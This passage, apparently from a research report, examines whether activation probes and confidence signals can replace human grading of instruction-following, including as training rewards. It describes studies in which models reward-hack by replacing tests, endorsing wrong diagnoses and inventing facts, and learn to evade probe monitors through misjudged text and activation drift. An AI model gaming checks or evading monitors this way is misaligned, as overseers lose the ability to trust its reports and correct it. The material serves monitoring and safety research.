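| 0.95 | 425 | 796 |

The probes that Heo and colleagues trained reached AUROC values of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks, which would have saved a useful amount on the weak models in their study. But probes with the same AUROC would save very little on a model that passes 95% of prompts, as the leading models do on IFEval.

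Visible features of the prompts can often reduce the number of responses to grade, too. The differences between LLaMA-2-7B's pass rates on the five instruction types in IFEval-simple explain 34% of the variance in its grades. An evaluator who grades equal numbers of each type therefore needs about 656 responses instead of 1,000, without a probe or access to the weights. By the conversion above, the model's probe, at 0.77, would reduce the number only to about 790.

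Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* that simple sampling rules also capture most of the benefit when the scores come from judges. They sorted responses into ten groups by score, graded the same proportion of each group and averaged the human grades. Adding the best correction of the kind described above then reduced the mean squared error by only 1 to 5% in their main comparisons. Evaluators could sort by a probe's scores in the same way.

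The labels needed to train the probe can also cancel the saving, because the method requires a predictor trained on data outside the graded sample. If training a probe takes 1,000 labels and the probe saves 250 per evaluation, it breaks even after four evaluations of the same model. An option that needs fewer labels is to split the graded sample in half, train a probe on each half and use it to correct the other half.

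### Uses in model evaluation

Several teams applied these methods to language models in 2026, using automatic scores computed from finished text, not from activations. Merad and colleagues estimated how often an AI assistant behaved unsafely in 568 conversations. A model judge's verdicts gave a rate of 65.5%, while experts' verdicts gave 52.5%, and the two sets of verdicts had a correlation of 0.59. Intervals based on the judge alone rarely contained the true rate, but intervals corrected with 100 expert labels contained it about as often as they should. By the formula, combining those 100 labels with the judge's verdicts gave the same precision as about 140 expert labels alone.

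Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, compared machine translation systems. When two systems translate the same texts, the share of human labels saved is the squared correlation between the differences in their human scores and the differences in their automatic scores. Applied to instruction-following, this means that separate probes used to rank models need not share a scale, because the graded sample corrects their difference. But a pair of probes saves labels only to the extent that they predict which prompts one model will succeed on and the other will fail on, and high accuracy on each model separately doesn't ensure that.

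Chatbot comparisons are less favourable, because model judges often disagree with people about which of two answers is better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences only 68% of the time. Its method is meant to reduce the number of human labels needed by first filtering out comparisons where the judge is likely to be wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested more elaborate rules that use a first batch of human labels to decide where to collect more. On a question-answering dataset, these rules gave more accurate estimates for 17 of 19 systems than a rule based on scores alone, but the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time. They also found that more accurate estimates for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best system.

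### Internal readings in production

Some developers already use internal readings on live systems, though for a different purpose. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that the company runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The team considers these tools too unreliable to be the main safeguard. Such a monitor can be useful even if it misses many problems, as long as other safeguards catch them and someone can investigate its alarms. A probe that replaced output grading would have no such backup, because nobody would grade the responses it had judged.

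## What happens when a model is trained on the signal

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve instruction-following, they base the reward on grades of the model's outputs. An internal signal could replace those grades only if it still tracks adherence after the model has learned to raise it.

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Selecting responses by their score weakens the link between score and quality, even without training. Suppose a probe's score is the sum of a response's true quality and an unrelated error, and both follow the same distribution. Responses that score 2 points above average are then, on average, 1 point better than the mean and 1 point overrated. Training can do more damage, because it changes how the model writes and what its activations contain. If the error is easier to increase than the quality,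 most of the gain in score will be error.

A score can rise without adherence for two reasons. One is misjudged text, where the model writes responses that break the instruction but still get a high score. The other is representation drift, a change in the model's activations for the same text, so that identical words get a different score than before. A researcher can separate the two by also running the trained model's responses through the original model. Let s(M, y) be the average score of responses y when the probe reads model M's activations, with 0 for the original model and its responses and 1 for the trained ones. Then

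$$s(M_1,y_1)-s(M_0,y_0)=\underbrace{s(M_1,y_1)-s(M_0,y_1)}_{\text{drift}}+\underbrace{s(M_0,y_1)-s(M_0,y_0)}_{\text{change in the text}}.$$

Suppose the average score rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the new responses score 0.75 when the original model reads them. Drift then accounts for 0.15 of the rise and the new text for the other 0.15. If output grading shows that the pass rate rose from 60% to 65%, then 0.05 of the new text's share is real improvement and 0.10 comes from misjudged text. The original model's scores alone can't be used to separate these two parts, because both raise the scores.

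### Drift without any pressure on the probe

Activations can drift even when nobody trains on the probe. Duan trained probes to detect four properties of prompts, such as harmfulness or the presence of personal information, and then updated Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B in up to 12 ways. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, changed the probes' median AUROC by less than 0.01. Fine-tuning lowered the median by 0.04 to 0.06, and between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05. About 14% fell below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

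The damage depended on the property being probed. Probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 in 57% of tests, but probes that separate dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them lost that much in only 8%. The latter stayed fairly stable even after fine-tuning on refusals, which fits the small AUROC changes that Tsatsos found between base and reasoning models. Drift is therefore a risk to check for, but it isn't certain.

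Longer training can make a probe useless. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that the performance of probes fitted to a model partway through training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. Undoing a rotation of the activations recovered only about half of the lost performance. In Duan's experiments, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 probes that needed it, without new labels.

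This repair may not be enough for measuring adherence, because the updated model may follow instructions that the old one broke. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked one model through 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning on programming. The model's accuracy at recalling information from the prompt fell from 59% to 51%, while the accuracy of a refitted probe showed no trend. A probe can therefore keep detecting information in the prompt while the model gets worse at using it.

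### Penalising what a monitor flags

Training a model on the signal adds another reason the score can be wrong. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks whose rewards had a loophole. On programming problems, the model could replace the tests with its own. In medical chats, it received half credit for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. In short biographies, the reward for detail was so high that the model could score better by inventing facts. They then penalised responses that a monitor flagged as cheating. The monitor was either a probe on the activations of the model being trained or a language-model judge. They ran each set-up with ten random seeds.

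Even with a simple penalty, the model learned to cheat on the programming task in most runs, with either kind of monitor. When the monitor was a probe, the model first produced text that the probe misjudged, and drift followed once cheating was common.

Other experiments with such penalties have had mixed results. Taufeeque and colleagues trained models against deception probes in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which Wong and colleagues cite as evidence that such training can produce either honesty or evasion. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that the outcome depends on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and regularization (a penalty for moving away from the original model). Contrary to the earlier work, Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty is enough to cause drift, even though the model receives only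 a number and training never adjusts the activations through the probe directly.

A probe's accuracy before training was a poor guide to its usefulness. On examples of cheating collected in advance, the programming probe had an AUROC of 0.84, the biography probe 0.68 and the medical probe 0.65. The programming probe failed when used as a simple penalty. After a redesign, the medical probe cut cheating by 22 percentage points, to the rate of a model trained without the loophole, but the biography probe cut it by only 9. The biography probe had detected 68% of the examples collected in advance, but only about 30% of the cheating that emerged during training.

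Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the true labels and flipping some at random. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy matched or beat real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The rewards in the programming task help to explain this. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flagged response loses 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earns

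$$0.5+3-0.9\times 3=0.8$$

on average. An honest attempt, which succeeds about 35% of the time, earns

$$0.5+0.35\times 3-0.1\times 3=1.25.$$

Random errors contain no pattern for the model to learn, so honesty keeps earning more reward than cheating throughout training. A real monitor's errors follow patterns. If it catches only half of some type of cheating, that type earns a reward of 2.0, and training will favour it. Similarly, in the derivation above, random labelling errors did not harm a probe's ranking, but errors tied to style did.

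At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for cheating and 0.65 for honesty, so the 70% monitor should not deter cheating for long. A monitor with random errors would need an accuracy above 82.5% for honesty to score higher than cheating. The 70% monitor did about as well as the real monitors, but this is mostly because the real monitors did badly.

Replacing the probe with a judge does not remove the problem. Four judges performed similarly before training, but models trained under the strongest, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% under Qwen3 235B. Training against Qwen3 235B lowered that judge's accuracy by 43% and that of the other three, which the model had never trained against, by 30 to 34%. Checking one automatic grader with another may therefore miss the failure.

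### Which redesigns helped

Wong and colleagues varied how strongly the monitor influenced the reward. Weak or rare penalties didn't stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but caused more drift in the probes, and in the most extreme set-up 40% of runs ended with the model giving useless answers. Dropping flagged responses from training instead of penalising them prevented drift completely, though some models still cheated in ways the probe misjudged. Even with perfect labels, dropping flagged responses failed in four runs out of ten, because training still rewarded responses in which the model tried to cheat but also solved the problem.

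Easier problems also led to less cheating. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard programming problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% on the easy ones, presumably because honest attempts at the easy problems earned a reward more often.

For the medical and biography tasks, the researchers used easier problems and a lower threshold for flagging. They also either switched to a stronger judge or dropped the responses that the probe flagged. The redesigned judge cut cheating by 23 points in medical chats and 86 points in biographies. The redesigned probe cut cheating by 22 points in medical chats but lowered performance by 1.2 points. In biographies, using easier problems and dropping flagged responses made the probe's results slightly worse, so these changes do not always help.

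A probe used as a training penalty can suppress cheating and still become a worse measure of it. The researchers trained a programming probe on cheating from three earlier runs, and it had an AUROC of 0.98 before training. Penalising the model with this probe suppressed cheating both when they repeated those runs and in seven new ones. But in the new runs, the probe's scores for the same text drifted down by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no drift in the repeated runs.

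In another run, the model never cheated. The probe wrongly flagged about 60% of its responses at first and almost none by the end. Anyone using that probe to measure behaviour would have reported a large improvement that had not happened.

### Refitting the probe during training

If drift makes a probe obsolete, developers can refit it as they train the model. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* compares fixed and refitted probes in the same experiment. The researchers took two models that comply with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusal behaviour, and used probes as the only signal for making them safer. In a second experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty.

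These probes act on the model more directly than a reward does, because training adjusts the weights to lower the probe's output. If z is the probe's score for a token, with positive values indicating harm, and T is the number of tokens in the response, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{probe}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\;1+z_t).$$

A token that scores 0.4 adds 1.4 to the sum, while one that scores −1.5 adds nothing. A second term keeps the model close to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions.

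Models trained with fixed probes stayed harmful although their scores improved. When the researchers refitted the probes after every model update, harmful responses became much less severe. Honesty also improved in the experiment with Qwen3-14B. The models' average scores on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following (IFEval) stayed about the same. Afterwards, a newly trained probe detected the property about as well as one trained on the original model, so training had not hidden it.

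The models sometimes improved in an unexpected way. They rarely refused harmful requests, and often reinterpreted them as harmless ones. When a user asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, for example, the retrained Llama gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The recipe is safe, but it isn't what the user asked for, and a harmfulness score doesn't rank an honest refusal above it. A reward for adherence could likewise favour responses that score well on the probe in a way nobody wanted.

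Refitting needed no new grades in this study. Each time, the researchers ran the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless responses through the updated model, and the labels stayed valid because the text had not changed. The same approach could work for adherence probes that read a finished response together with its instruction, like the ones Rocchetti and Ferrara trained on supplied text. It would not work for readings taken before the model generates a response, because those labels depend on what the current model will write. Every refit would then require new responses and new grades, which would eliminate most of the reduction in grading.

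### Rewards from a frozen copy

Another way to deal with drift is to keep the trained model's activations out of the reward. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) did this in *Features as Rewards*, where they taught Gemma-3-12B to correct its own factual errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, labelled the claims in a large set of responses, and the researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce those labels. When a probe flags a claim, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes estimate whether a retraction or correction solves the problem, and their estimate is the main part of the reward.

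During training, the reward probes read the original Gemma's activations as it processes the new model's text. The original Gemma's weights never change, so the same text always gets the same score. In the notation above, the reward uses s(M₀, y₁), which removes drift. The probes can still misjudge text, as any judge can.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, but most of that did not come from a more truthful model:

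| Source of the reduction | Share of the original hallucinations |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer errors | 10% |
| Corrections inserted in the text make the rest of the response more accurate | 35% |
| Corrections resolve errors already made | 13% |

The system also chose each correction in this test from 32 attempts, with help from the reward probes. Without corrections inserted in the text, the trained model's reduction was 31%. The original Gemma achieved about the same reduction with only monitoring and inserted corrections. The probes were therefore useful as monitors during use, but the evidence that they work as a reward comes from a smaller effect.

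That smaller effect looks real. The trained model's responses contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it didn't become more truthful by saying less. Gemini rated its responses better than the original model's in 50.9% of comparisons, so overall quality did not suffer. The reward probes also worked about as well for choosing corrections when they read the trained model's activations as when they read the original's, which suggests little harmful drift over 360 training steps. However, Prasad and colleagues measured hallucinations with Gemini, the same grader that had labelled the probes' training data. They checked its grading by hand, but a consistent error by Gemini could affect both the reward and the result.

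Computing rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, roughly one-ninetieth of the estimated $344,064 for Gemini with web search. That figure excludes the cost of labelling the probes' training data. A probe could save similar amounts on other instructions that require an expensive judge, such as "cite only claims that your sources support".

### Making the request easier to decode

Ji and colleagues ran the first experiment in this report that trained a model to follow instructions better. They used the robot models in which they had found a modest link between probe accuracy and success. Their method, linear-decodability supervision, trains a model so that a linear probe can more easily identify which object the instruction refers to.

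The training data pair the same camera image with several instructions and mark where each object is. Small linear classifiers at three layers predict which parts of the image show the requested object. The model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{FM}}+0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}},$$

where the first term is the usual loss on recorded demonstrations and the second is the error of the classifiers. The robot never sees a demonstration of the alternative instructions, and the researchers remove the classifiers after training.

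They tested the models on LIBERO-CF, which puts robots in familiar scenes and gives them instructions that differ from the ones they learned there.

| Model | New instructions, before | New instructions, after | Original tasks, before | Original tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWAM | 5.1% | 65.1% | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| InternW0-Δ | 23.5% | 74.6% | 96.0% | 96.8% |
| LingBot-VA | 12.3% | 29.8% | 89.0% | 88.2% |

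Smaller gains also appeared in scenes that had no object labels during training, where OpenWAM succeeded in 49.6% of attempts, compared with 61.5% in scenes with labels. On a real robot, OpenWAM and LingBot-VA had always pressed the wrong button when a habit from training conflicted with the instruction. After the new training, each model pressed the right button in all ten of its trials.

Ji and colleagues explain this as a competition between the instruction and the robot's habits. They estimated the part of OpenWAM's activations that changes when the instruction names a different object. Adding 32 times this component to the activations, without any training, raised success on a subset of tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. Decodability training made the component about four times as large and left its direction nearly unchanged, so it seems to have strengthened a signal the model already used to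 choose its actions. Many of the probe directions in the earlier steering experiments did not influence behaviour, so making them easier to read would probably do little to improve it.

This form of training also makes it harder to raise scores without making them more accurate. Training on a reward favors a high score whether or not it is accurate. Here, the classifier must mark the green cup under one instruction and reject it under another, so raising every score would increase the loss.

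A better signal still didn't guarantee a better outcome. When instructions specified where to put an object, LingBot-VA brought it to the right place in 20.0% of attempts after decodability training, up from 16.0%. But its success rate fell from 14.4% to 13.2%, because it grasped the object properly in only 64.4% of attempts, down from 95.2%. OpenWAM reached for the right object in 90.3% of LIBERO-CF attempts but completed the task in only 65.1%. A signal that measures only whether the model has identified the right object would miss these later failures. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem because they judged success by what the robots did.

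### Rewarding a model's own confidence

A model's confidence is an internal signal that requires neither a probe nor labels. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced Intuitor, a method that uses it as the only reward. For a vocabulary of V words with probabilities p₁ to p_V, the self-certainty of one prediction is

$$c=-\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log(V p_v),$$

and the reward is the average over the response. With a vocabulary of four words, equal probabilities give 0. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 give 0.43, and probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08. The formula doesn't depend on which word is correct.

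Such rewards help at first and then do harm. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared four confidence rewards and one based on agreement between a model's answers. On maths problems, the agreement reward initially worked about as well as grading against the correct answers. With continued training, accuracy fell under nearly every setting tried, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole response also led to very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty per word led to repetition.

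He and colleagues trace the pattern to the way these rewards strengthen whatever the model already prefers. If π(y) is the probability of response y and r(y) its reward, the ideal result of one round of training is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y)=\frac{\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. A simple confidence reward is log π(y), which turns the numerator into π(y) to the power 1 + 1/β. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and β is 1. Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the first answer's share rises to 69%, 84% and 96%. The same happens whether that answer is right or wrong.

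This also explains the early gains, because if a model is usually right when it is confident, reinforcing its confident answers makes it more accurate. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems. Training strengthened the model's original preference on 22 of them and changed whether its preferred answer was right on the other three. They also found that training on small sets of problems can avoid the collapse.

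In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that in two of their three models, self-certainty rose while accuracy on held-out maths problems fell to zero. They then tried a more careful method, which compares the most and least certain parts of several responses to the same problem and rewards a response only if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. The table gives average accuracy on 12 maths and science benchmarks.

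| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Selective method | Correct answers as the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |

The selective method's figures come from the end of training, while Intuitor's come from its best point in training, which the researchers could identify only by grading its answers on held-out problems. Lu and colleagues therefore show that careful use of confidence can preserve most of the gain, and on two models it did better than rewarding correct answers.

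A little outside grading also helps. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), training on confidence alone produced the highest self-certainty and the lowest accuracy of the settings compared, while training on confidence plus 100 labelled examples led to steady improvement. Which examples are labelled can matter as much as how many. In an experiment with the agreement reward described in *Checking the Checkers*, providing correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

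These studies measured correctness. Confidence is probably a worse reward for following instructions, because an instruction often asks for something the model would not otherwise do. In Rana's experiment, for example, the prompt forbids the obvious answer "Paris", so a model that strongly prefers "Paris" would earn a high confidence reward for breaking the rule.

### How the designs compare

The experiments differ in which activations the signal comes from and in whether anything outside the model corrects it.

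| Training method | Activations used | Outside information during training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe penalty, Wong and colleagues | Model in training | Flawed tests | Most programming runs ended in cheating |
| Fixed probe, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* | Model in training | None | Models stayed harmful |
| Refitted probe, same study | Model in training | The same labelled texts after every update | Much less harmful |
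| Probe reward, Prasad and colleagues | Frozen copy | None | 10% fewer hallucinations from the model itself |
| Decodability training, Ji and colleagues | Model in training | Locations of the requested objects | Large gains in two models, a smaller one in the third |
| Intuitor | Model in training | None | Early gains, then collapse |

Only the contrast between fixed and refitted probes comes from a single experiment. The other rows also differ in model, task and length of training, so they can't show that a frozen copy is safer than the alternatives. A fair test would be to train the same model twice on the same probe, once with frozen activations and once with live ones, and grade the responses from both runs.

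Neither remedy for drift solves the problem of misjudged text. A frozen copy repeats its mistakes on every response that exploits them. Refitting on old texts corrects for changes in the activations but adds no examples of the new kinds of failure that training may produce. Someone has to grade some of the model's latest responses to learn about those failures.

Checking the probe against graded outputs during training need not take much grading. A run like those of Wong and colleagues produces 256 responses in each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in total. Grading 100 random responses at each of ten points in training would cover about 1% of them. If the probe's average score were 0.90 and the true pass rate were 65%, the pass rate estimated from each sample would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so a single check would almost certainly reveal the gap.
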